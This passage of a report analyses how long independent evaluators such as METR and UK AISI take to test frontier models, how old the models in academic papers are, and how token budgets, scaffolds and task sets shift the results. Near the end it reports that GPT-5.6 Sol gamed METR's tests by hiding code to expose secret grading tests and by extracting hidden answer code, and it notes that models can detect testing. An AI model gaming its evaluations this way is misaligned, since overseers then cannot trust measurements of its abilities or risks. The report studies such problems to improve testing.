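| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 55 | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 15 | 25% |

METR published its result for GPT-5.2 on 4 February 2026, 55 days after the model's release. GPT-5.2's time in the lead on METR's measure was almost over by then, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the next day. METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.6 much sooner after release, and the next leader took longer to arrive, so three quarters of the model's time in the lead remained. That lead lasted 61 days, until the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Only selected users could get Claude Mythos Preview, so most customers had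 nothing better than Claude Opus 4.6 by METR's measure for longer than 61 days.

Small differences in the estimates can change these shares a lot. METR estimates 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.9 for GPT-5.2, but the margins of error overlap, running from 2.7 to 10.4 hours and from 3.3 to 13.6. Treating the two as equal means that Claude Opus 4.5 kept its lead for 73 days, until February, which lowers its share from 147% to 34%. The nine shares do not steadily rise or fall, and the zeros are again models that METR had tested before release.

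METR published its result for Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after the model's release, which is longer than the model's lead on Epoch AI's index lasted (at most 61 days).

In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra took first place on the index with a score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 only two days before GPT-6 Astra came out, so any lead it had ended before most testers could have finished a single evaluation. GPT-6 Astra lost first place no later than 9 November, when Anthropic announced Fable 5.2, so its lead lasted at most 67 days. METR's update came 78 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, or at least 116% of the length of its lead. The UK AI Security Institute's report on the model's hacking abilities came after 89 days, or at least 133%.

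A late result can also leave forecasters with old data. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, made a median forecast that time horizons would reach 24 hours by December. The longest measured at that point was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 had been out for 34 days, but METR didn't publish its slightly higher figure for another three weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the forecast already looked much too low by early March, after METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Knowing GPT-5.2's result would have added only an hour to the starting point, so the delay explains little of the error. A delay would matter more when the unmeasured model is a big step up, as Claude Opus 4.6 was during the 15 days before METR published its result.

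## Which models academic studies evaluate

The typical academic evaluation covers models more than a year old by the time it appears, and most come out after the developer has released a successor. The age of the tested models rose steeply between 2023 and 2025 and may since have levelled off. Peer review accounts for the smaller part of this delay. The rest comes from slow research, researchers choosing older models, or both, but the available data can't separate the two.

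### Model age and time to first evaluation

Studies of the academic literature measure how old the models tested in published papers were, or how far they trailed the best models. METR's log gives the number of days from a model's release to its result. These measures can differ widely. If researchers publish ten papers on a model, one a month after its release and nine after two years, the average age of the model in those papers is almost 22 months, but its first evaluation took one month.

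GPT-4 was the most capable model tested in 1,148 of the 2025 papers that Gringras and Salahshoor collected. Those papers appeared about two years or more after GPT-4's release, but many other papers had evaluated it much earlier.

The average age excludes models that no academic ever tests. Measuring the wait for a first academic evaluation would require starting from a list of models, as Reuel and colleagues did for social-impact reports, and treating the untested ones as censored. None of the studies below does this. For general capabilities, the first independent result rarely comes from a journal, since benchmark operators can score a new model within a day.

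### How far papers trail the frontier

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, for terms such as "LLM", "ChatGPT" and "Claude", and found 112,303 candidate papers. They then used a DeepSeek model to screen the titles and abstracts, and kept the 18,574 papers that test a named model on an applied task and report a numerical result. If a paper tests several models, they count only the most capable one.

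They measure the distance to the frontier in ECI points:

gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model in the paper

Epoch AI calculates the index by estimating the difficulty of every benchmark and the ability of every model together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful.

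The median gap between the model a paper tested and the best one available is 10.45 points, across the 12,668 papers whose model has a score. That is larger than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It equals roughly ten months of progress, since the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period. About 17% of papers tested the best model available, and the median gap ranges from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education.

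The gap grows by 4.07 points with each year of publication because academics are moving to better models only about two thirds as fast as the frontier advances.

#### Older models and weaker versions

Some of this gap comes from researchers' choice of model rather than from delay. Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish temporal lag, which arises when better models have come out since the tested one, from tier lag, which arises when researchers test a weaker model although its developer offers a stronger one of about the same age. A team that tests GPT-4o mini when it could have used GPT-4o has a tier lag, and would be well behind the frontier even if it published the next day.

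A paper counts as showing tier lag if a stronger version of the model it tested came out within 90 days of the tested one and before the tests. In the 4,014 papers that meet this condition, the median difference between the two versions is 12.63 points on Epoch AI's capability scale, but this figure depends heavily on the release dates and capability index used. In 2,588 of the papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose release dates in the data are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, which would exclude the pair and lower the median to 8.54. On Artificial Analysis's capability index, the median is zero. The condition also guarantees a positive difference on Epoch AI's scale, so these figures measure the size of tier lag only where it exists.

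#### The assumed test dates

The gap depends on when the researchers ran their tests, and most papers don't give the date. Gringras and Salahshoor had usable dates for only 872 papers. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later.

A paper published on 1 September 2025 would therefore count as having tested its model on 5 March, when o1 led Epoch AI's index. The true gap is larger if the researchers ran their tests in mid-August, because their model should then be compared with GPT-5, and smaller if they ran them in 2024.

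The next table shows how much this matters. The last column converts points into months at 12.5 points a year.

| Assumed time from testing to publication | Median gap in points | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.84 | 14 |
| 180 days (the headline figure) | 10.45 | 10 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 4 |
| Stated dates only | 3.52 | 3 |

The last row covers the 746 papers that state a test date and evaluate a model whose score can be compared with the frontier. Their gap is a third of the headline figure, and there are two plausible reasons.

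One possible explanation is that researchers usually test models much earlier than 180 days before publication. The 365-day assumption gives almost the same result as the stated dates, which is consistent with this. But that assumption also artificially lowers the gap, because it treats any model less than a year old at publication as tested on its release day, when it was most likely to be at or near the frontier.

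The other reason is that papers that state a date may not be typical. Their authors may be more careful in general, including in their choice of model. Gringras and Salahshoor could look for dates only in papers with accessible full text, which come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, when the gap was smaller. Medical papers state a date 28% of the time and coding papers 5%. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would show how much of the drop comes from using the stated dates and how much from the selection of papers.

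Either way, the evidence that researchers test models almost a generation behind the frontier is much weaker than the number of papers suggests. Researchers may be only three or four months behind when they run their tests. By publication, the gap is about 14 months of progress, as the first row of the table shows. That figure hardly depends on the assumption, because the row compares nearly every paper with the frontier on its publication date. It is also the more relevant figure for anyone using the literature to learn what current AI can do.

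The gap also grows under every assumption that Gringras and Salahshoor tried, but the rate is less certain and can be as low as 1.83 points a year.

#### Other weaknesses

Many papers say only "ChatGPT", which has run on different models over time. Gringras and Salahshoor treat it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, whatever the paper's date. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model counts as GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of those papers name such a model. Most of the others don't give a version. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead assigned "ChatGPT" to a model by date, the overall median fell to 9.01 points, so the missing versions matter less than the test dates.

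Gringras and Salahshoor also found it harder than expected to identify a paper's main model. Two human coders agreed on it in 72% of the 177 papers they both included, below the standard set in advance. The research plan required a halt at that point, but the check the researchers actually ran measured something easier, and they continued. They later replaced the coders' judgment with a fixed rule that selects the highest-scoring model. In the hand-checked sample, the median gap is 9.75 points under this rule and 12.63 points for the model the humans settled on, so the rule probably makes papers look somewhat more up to date than they are.

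Gringras and Salahshoor checked their search against two OpenAlex topics and estimate that it found only about 60% of the relevant papers in them. The papers it missed seem to have tested models slightly further behind the frontier. A large gap does not show that a paper's conclusion is wrong, because nobody reran the experiments on newer models.

### Medical research

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the age of models instead of their capability. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical research, published between January 2023 and June 2026. The number of records per quarter grew 45-fold over that time. Fixed text patterns picked out the names of models in titles and abstracts, which was enough to calculate a lag for 5,775 records, about half:

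lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the latest release in the newest model family named

The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in mid-2026. Much of that rise was unavoidable, because ChatGPT had been out for only a few months in early 2023, so papers about it couldn't have a long lag yet.

#### What would have happened without newer models

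If researchers never changed which models they tested, and developers stopped updating those models, the tested models would get one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues asked how much of this ageing researchers had avoided by switching to newer models.

To illustrate the method, suppose that in 2023, 80% of papers test model family A and 20% test family B, and the latest version of each is one quarter old. Two years later, A has had no updates, B's latest version is again one quarter old, and only 40% of papers test A.

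| | Share testing A | Lag of A | Share testing B | Lag of B | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 80% | 1 | 20% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2025, with the 2023 mix | 80% | 9 | 20% | 1 | 7.4 |
| 2025, with the real mix | 40% | 9 | 60% | 1 | 4.2 |

If studies had kept evaluating the same mix of models, the mean lag would have grown by 6.4 quarters. It grew by 3.2, so switching models offset half of the increase.

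In the medical papers, the lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if the mix of models evaluated had stayed as it was in 2023, reaching 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so the move to newer models offset 56% of the growth (1 − 0.329/0.753, with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 65%). Medical researchers therefore moved to newer models a little over half as fast as they needed to to keep the lag constant.

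The method is sound, but some of the dates it uses are unreliable. As in the other study, "ChatGPT" without a version counts as GPT-3.5, a family that Bin Tareaf and colleagues class as discontinued, with its last release in early 2023. A paper from mid-2026 that mentions only ChatGPT therefore gets a lag of 13 quarters, even if it evaluated the newest version. The published text pattern would also classify "ChatGPT-4o" as GPT-3.5, because it matches "GPT-4" only at the start of a word. GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT account for 2,070 records, so the effect could be large.

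The list of release dates also ends in 2025, so a paper on Claude from the second quarter of 2026 counts as two quarters behind, even though Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 in February. The list marks Kimi as discontinued since 2023, two years before Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking. Errors like these make the lag look longer than it was.

Dating papers by model family can instead understate the lag. A paper published in late 2025 that tested the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a true lag of 11 quarters, but its recorded lag is two quarters because GPT-4.1, released in the second quarter of 2025, belongs to the same family. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed that every paper used the oldest version in its family, the growth in the lag doubled to 0.673 quarters per quarter.

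#### Randomised trials

Randomised trials, the strongest evidence in medicine, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, compared with one quarter for the median preprint (a paper posted without peer review). Adjusted for publication date, the models tested in trials were 4.62 quarters older than those in ordinary empirical studies.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials test older models mainly because of which models researchers choose, and that researchers could fix this by choosing differently. They found that 62% of trials tested a discontinued model family, against 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still being developed, the trials' models were only 0.02 quarters older. They therefore reject the time needed for approval, recruitment and follow-up as the main cause.

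The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. Only 58 trials named a model, and only 22 of those named a family still in development. The paper stresses this limitation, but more trials wouldn't help much, because its method of dating models hides slow research in both groups.

Within an active model family, the recorded lag depends on when the paper appeared, not on which version the researchers used. For example, a trial that began in 2023 with the original GPT-4 and reported at the end of 2025 has a recorded lag of two quarters, even though it took more than two years. A preprint written in a week and published on the same day as the trial's results has the same recorded lag. Comparing fast and slow studies by this measure is therefore almost certain to show no difference.

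A trial that began in spring 2023 with GPT-3.5 and reported its results two years later would count as a study of a discontinued model family. GPT-3.5 still ran the free version of ChatGPT when the trial began, so the researchers had chosen a widely used current product, which went out of date while they worked. The analysis would attribute the whole lag to their choice of model.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. Trials fall into two groups, one with recent models and one with very old ones, so the median depends on which group is larger. If eight of the 36 trials in the older group had used an active family instead, the median trial would probably have been similar to other studies. A few abstracts that say "ChatGPT-4" could cause that many classification errors. The means differ by only 1.57 quarters, which is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

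Someone would need to compare the model in each trial with the best one available when the trial began to tell whether the researchers chose an outdated model or a better one came out later.

### Peer review, slow research or model choice

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) provides the best evidence on where the delay occurs. It covers 1,845 publications that compare or assess language models. The newest model in each was a median of 474 days old at publication, or almost 16 months. For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili also had the date the journal received the manuscript, which separates the model's age at submission from the time between submission and publication.

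| Interval | Median |
|---|---|
| Model release to receipt by the journal | 299 days |
| Receipt to online publication | 137 days |

More than two thirds of the delay had usually built up before the paper was submitted to a journal. Among articles whose newest model had a successor by the time of publication, 81% were submitted when a successor was already out. Faster peer review could typically save at most four or five months.

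The 299 days may reflect a combination of models that were already old when the research began, long experiments, and earlier submissions to other journals. If long experiments caused most of the delay, more demanding studies should be further behind. Gabashvili's other results weakly suggest that they aren't. At submission or posting, the models in complex evaluations were about as old (275 days) as those in basic ones (266 days). Evaluations that relied on human judges used somewhat older models than automated ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and Gabashvili could classify the type of judge in only 40% of cases.

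Models tested in preprints were about 109 days younger than those tested in manuscripts at the time of journal submission, after adjusting for year and how the papers were found. Neither figure includes time spent in peer review, so people who post preprints seem to work faster or choose newer models. The difference was not statistically significant in a second analysis that also adjusted for other factors, including which model the researchers tested.

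Even preprints can evaluate old models. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) checked 40 papers and reports by hand and found a median model age of 56 days for preprints and 395 days for journal articles. But in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old. Iacono picked the 40 for variety, so the medians don't describe the literature as a whole. The three preprints do show that some researchers choose old models, or delay posting their results, even when no journal is holding them up.

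### Whether the gap is still growing

Gabashvili's figures by year of publication suggest that the typical delay has stopped growing.

| Year | Median model age | Oldest tenth: at least | Published after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 246 days | 365 days | 69% |
| 2024 | 482 days | 654 days | 90% |
| 2025 | 557 days | 996 days | 92% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 531 days | 1,295 days | 97% |

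The early rise is hard to interpret because the sample changed over time. Most papers from 2023 and 2024 came from existing systematic reviews, mainly medical ones, while most later papers came from new searches. The evidence for the levelling-off is stronger, because the median also fell slightly, from 537 to 523 days, among papers from the new searches alone.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the two larger studies. The papers Gringras and Salahshoor studied run to April 2026, and those Bin Tareaf and colleagues studied run to June. Both studies fit a single trend line through the whole period, including the steep rise after 2023. A gap in capability can also keep widening while the age of the evaluated models stays the same, if progress at the frontier speeds up.

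Different methods now give similar figures for the age of the models evaluated in medical papers. Gabashvili cites an analysis by Kim, Landman and Sundaram of 5,343 medical papers, which found a median model age of 14.2 months at publication. The health papers in Gabashvili's own sample have the same median. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a higher mean of about eighteen months for mid-2026, but a few very old models raise a mean more than a median.

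Scientists have meanwhile become quicker to take up new models. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 models across more than 108,000 papers that cite them. With each later release year, the time until a model's use peaked fell by 27%, and its useful life in research fell by 23%.

Researchers can be adopting new models faster even while published studies still evaluate old ones. Trišović's papers include any active use of a model in research, while the other studies look mostly at evaluations in applied fields such as medicine, where some authors still use GPT-4. A constant delay also matters more when models have shorter lifespans.

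### Missing versions and test dates

An old result can still be useful if readers know exactly what the researchers tested and when. How often papers report this depends on how strictly one defines it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues count a paper as identifying its model if the title or abstract gives a version name, an access date or a technical setting. By that standard, the share of medical papers that identify their model rose from 38% in 2023 to 74% in 2026. Randomised trials had the lowest share of any empirical design, as half of those that named a model family didn't make clear in the title or abstract which version they had tested.

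Iacono asked for a dated version or something equally precise, since a name like "GPT-4o" covers several releases. Only seven of the 40 papers and reports gave one. Papers give test dates less often than model names, and there is no sign that they are including dates more often. Gringras and Salahshoor found that just 21% of full papers on models with a reasoning mode state whether it was on. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (about 1%) reported every setting that applied to their model.

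These omissions matter more because many abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% do, and the practice is becoming more common. A doctor who reads in such an abstract that "LLMs fail" at a diagnosis can't tell that the study used a small model from two years earlier. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist for journals and say that its core items, such as the exact model version and the reasoning setting, would add about two sentences to most papers.

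Iacono distinguishes a model's age from what he calls "claim currency", the extent to which a conclusion still holds after the technology changes. One new release can make a ranking of models outdated, while a finding about whether students trust chatbots may last for years. Repeating the tests on a newer model would show which conclusions still hold, but only three of the 40 papers and reports Iacono examined clearly did this.

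Often nobody can repeat the original test because the developer has withdrawn the model. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of these mentions, the developer had retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within the next two years. Only 2.9% of mentions were of a model that had already been retired, but the share was far higher for some models. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after Anthropic retired it in October 2025. OpenAI scheduled the original GPT-5 for retirement on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release.

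This problem doesn't affect models with downloadable weights, because researchers can keep a copy, but these models made up only 12% of the mentions. If a journal article about any other model takes 16 months to appear, other researchers may have little time to check it.

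## What more testing time changes in the results

More testing time can change a result a lot if testers use it for longer runs, a better setup or repairs to faulty tasks. When UK AISI gave the best models 20 times as many tokens per task, the length of hacking task they could complete rose from about two hours to about 14. On some other benchmarks, larger token budgets made almost no difference. Extra time does little when the tasks are too easy for the model, or when the model can detect that it is being tested.

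These experiments varied computing budgets rather than days of access, so they are only indirect evidence about longer testing windows. METR's account of its own procedure helps relate computing budgets to days of access because it describes which parts of a test take up the time.

### Inside METR's one to two weeks

To measure a model's time horizon, METR first connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns their results. An unreleased model needs access controls, and its programming interface may behave in unfamiliar ways. For a downloadable model, METR has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of METR's private tasks.

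The next step is elicitation, the search for the tools and settings that bring out the model's full ability. METR does this on a small development set, separate from the test tasks, because tuning the setup on those would inflate the score. Staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability.

METR then makes six attempts at each task in the main set. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists 228 tasks, of which 66 are very short. Six attempts at each of the other 162 would be 972 runs, close to METR's figure of about 1,000. METR has to restart some runs when the software breaks or a task turns out to be faulty.

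After the runs finish, language models and keyword searches flag those that look like cheating, and staff search for more by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, since a model that ran out might have finished the task with more. The runs take only about a day of METR's one to two weeks, so a faster computer would save very little time.

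### A time budget

The time a tester needs is the sum of several stages:

time needed = setup + elicitation + run time + reruns + review + reporting + developer's response

The run time depends on how many runs can go at once, but only up to a point:

run time = total hours of all runs ÷ number running at once, or the length of the longest run, whichever is greater

Suppose that 1,000 runs take two hours each on average and the longest takes 20 hours. With 100 running at once, the 2,000 hours of runs take 20 hours to complete. Doubling the computing power to run 200 at once would cut that figure to 10 hours, but the tester would still have to wait 20 hours for the longest run.

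The next table applies the formula to two imaginary tests. In one, the longest run takes less than a day, and in the other it takes a week. All the figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Days, shorter tasks | Days, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | 1 | 1 |
| Elicitation | 2 | 2 |
| Run time | 1 | 7 |
| Reruns | 1 | 7 |
| Review | 3 | 3 |
| Reporting | 2 | 2 |
| Developer's response | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 25 |

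The first test takes eight days to the end of the review, in line with METR's one to two weeks. The second takes almost twice as long, although the people involved do no extra work. It would just fit into the European code's 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. Testers can save some time by starting the longest runs first and reviewing the others while those continue.

Reruns are the hardest stage to plan for. METR had to collect its main results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max again after a late warning about a possible bug. A tester whose access ended that day would have had results only from a possibly faulty model.

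Developers can also redact evidence, which readers then can't check however long the testing lasted. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

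### Why longer tasks need longer windows

Many software benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10 per task, and their runs last minutes or at most hours, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a test, developed with METR, in which models have to rebuild whole programs without seeing the original code. One run of this test lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

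That single run was longer than most of the access windows that private testers have disclosed. If the run time in the table were 19 days, the total would be 30 days even without reruns.

For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI makes three attempts at each of 30 tasks and limits each attempt to seven days and 10 billion tokens. If all 90 attempts used the full seven days, they would take 630 days one after another, or seven days if they all ran at once. Extra computing power could not shorten the testing to less than seven days. A shorter time limit could, but a model that needed five days for a task would fail it under a three-day limit.

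A model can sometimes finish in hours a task that would take a person weeks. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer between two and 17 weeks. Faster models could therefore shorten the longest run, but adding more copies of the same model can't. At a hypothetical speed of 100 tokens a second, a model needs almost three hours to write a million tokens and more than a day to write ten million.

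Longer tasks tend to need more computing. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks. AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. The exact relationship is less clear, because AISI also gives an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0 for how tokens grow with human time. At that rate, an hour-long task should need only 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, which is less than the rough figures imply.

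Several short runs are no real substitute for one long run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared one long attempt at a task with ten shorter attempts that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any of them succeeded. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, the average score rose from 0.50 with one attempt to 0.78 with ten. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it rose only from 0.63 to 0.65, and three of the newer models did worse with ten attempts than with one. On long tasks, each short attempt has to repeat the early steps and may run out of tokens before it gets any further.

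UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough. This frees compute for harder tasks, but it doesn't shorten the longest necessary run.

### What larger budgets revealed

In March 2026, UK AISI and the security company Irregular reported on tests that let models work for much longer than usual. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each organisation used some of its own private hacking tasks to test models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and sees the result. When a model's working memory filled up, software condensed the earlier steps so that the model could continue.

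The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A test that stopped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as failures. Recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field, and gained more from the extra tokens than older models did.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate AISI measured by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size took twice as many tokens. If a run's length is proportional to its token use, going from two days to four adds only about as much as going from one to two. The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so money was not much of an obstacle at this scale. AISI cautions that the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely, and that the results might not apply outside hacking.

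The later AISI study expressed the effect as a time horizon, here the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the best models from roughly two hours to 14. With the smaller budget, AISI had found that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress, so a tester using the smaller budget could have underestimated a new model by more than a year of progress.

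The 14-hour figure is rough, so the size of the effect is much less well established than its direction. The longest of AISI's hacking tasks takes a person 12 hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, so 14 hours appears to be an extrapolation beyond the test. AISI had also said that without the 2.5-million limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate a time horizon.

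#### Other subjects

McFadyen and colleagues, who work mostly at UK AISI, tested whether the effect holds outside hacking. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could keep submitting answers within an attempt. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, or over the top of the range where the usual budget varies.

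| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget in tokens | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

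The software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets are already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The HealthBench score hardly moved with a budget 625 times larger, which is stronger evidence that a larger budget doesn't always help. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program, and help little when it gets weak feedback or none.

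The two large gains should be read with some caution. The FrontierMath figure rests on 12 problems, so solving one more would raise a model's score by more than eight points. In half the attempts, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right and could keep trying until they found the correct one. On Humanity's Last Exam, this nearly doubled the gain, from 8.3 points to 15.5. Even without this feedback, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, although a user wouldn't know which one to trust.

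METR's software tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are a counterexample. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt but found only a modest benefit beyond the first 5 million, so longer runs would have changed little for that model and those tasks.

Newer models gain more from large token budgets, so AISI's trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If testers keep using small budgets while models improve, they will underestimate the newest models' capabilities most.

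### Setup and checking can move a score either way

The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the budget. METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's usual scaffold. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for a different kind of work. The comparison is approximate because METR couldn't run both scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. But a tester with time to try only the developer's scaffold could have underestimated the model's time horizon by more than half.

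Some changes of setup have a smaller effect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on METR's old and new testing software, using the same tasks. The estimated time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 for o3 and rose from 122 to 164 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these changes were well within the margins of error.

Checking the results also takes time, and the table shows what it did to METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

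| Scoring | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method, with cheating as failure | 2 h 42 min |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counted as success | About 3 h 50 min |
| Both changes | About 5 h 15 min |

Removing faulty tasks raised the estimate, but METR warns that its search for them was biased because it looked only at failed runs. It would have missed tasks that a model could too easily pass by accident.

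All four figures lie within METR's original margin of error, which ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. They are also far below 20 hours, which METR still considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was studying. Two weeks was therefore enough to answer METR's question about this model, even though the measurement was imprecise. A model close to a danger threshold would need a more careful test, because any of these choices could move its result across the threshold.

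### Testing safeguards

Unlike tests of ability, tests of safeguards are searches for a weakness. One success proves that a weakness exists, but testers who find none might just have stopped too soon.

Suppose experts need 40 hours on average to find a way past a safeguard, and their chance of finding it is the same in every hour. Their chance of finding it within h hours is then 1 − e^(−h/40).

| Expert hours | Chance of finding the weakness |
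|---|---|
| 20 | 39% |
| 40 | 63% |
| 80 | 86% |
| 160 | 98% |

After 20 hours, testers would more likely than not miss the weakness and report finding nothing. The number of expert hours behind such a report is therefore more informative than the number of days. Four people working for 20 hours each have the same chance of finding the weakness as one person working for 80, so in this case a larger team can make up for a short window.

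That no longer holds when each discovery builds on an earlier one, or when the developer repairs a weakness and the testers have to try again. Repairs and repeat tests have to be done one after another.

### When more days would not help

In June 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited faults in the test instead of doing the task, a problem METR couldn't have solved just by testing for longer. In some runs, the model hid code in a draft submission to reveal the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

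METR calculated the time horizon in three ways and considered none of the results robust.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon in hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 | Not given |

The usual method gives 11.3 hours, but a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids that problem, but METR then has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

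With more time, METR could have fixed the loopholes and rerun those tasks, or changed the instructions, since it believes their wording affects how often models cheat. But the repaired tasks would still have been too easy, because two of the three estimates are far above the 16 hours that METR's tasks can reliably measure.

METR could still assess risk using other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. For that question, OpenAI's evidence was more useful than another week of runs would have been.

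#### Too few long tasks

METR's January 2026 task set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Running each task 60 times instead of six would make the success rates more precise, but it wouldn't add harder tasks or make the human times more accurate.

A few tasks can therefore have a large effect on the result. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them. METR thinks the model was simply very good at a few optimisation tasks.

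The way METR fits its curve can also lower a model's time horizon when the model's record improves. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper and reached 50% success at a shorter task length.

Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. One of the main contributors to METR's original paper admits to having "no idea" whether the true time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

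The same proportional increase in time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

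Better tasks would solve more of these problems than longer testing windows, and METR can build them between releases, though this has not been simple. According to one reply in *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, MirrorCode was meant to help fill the gap, but its tasks turned out to be less representative of the existing set.

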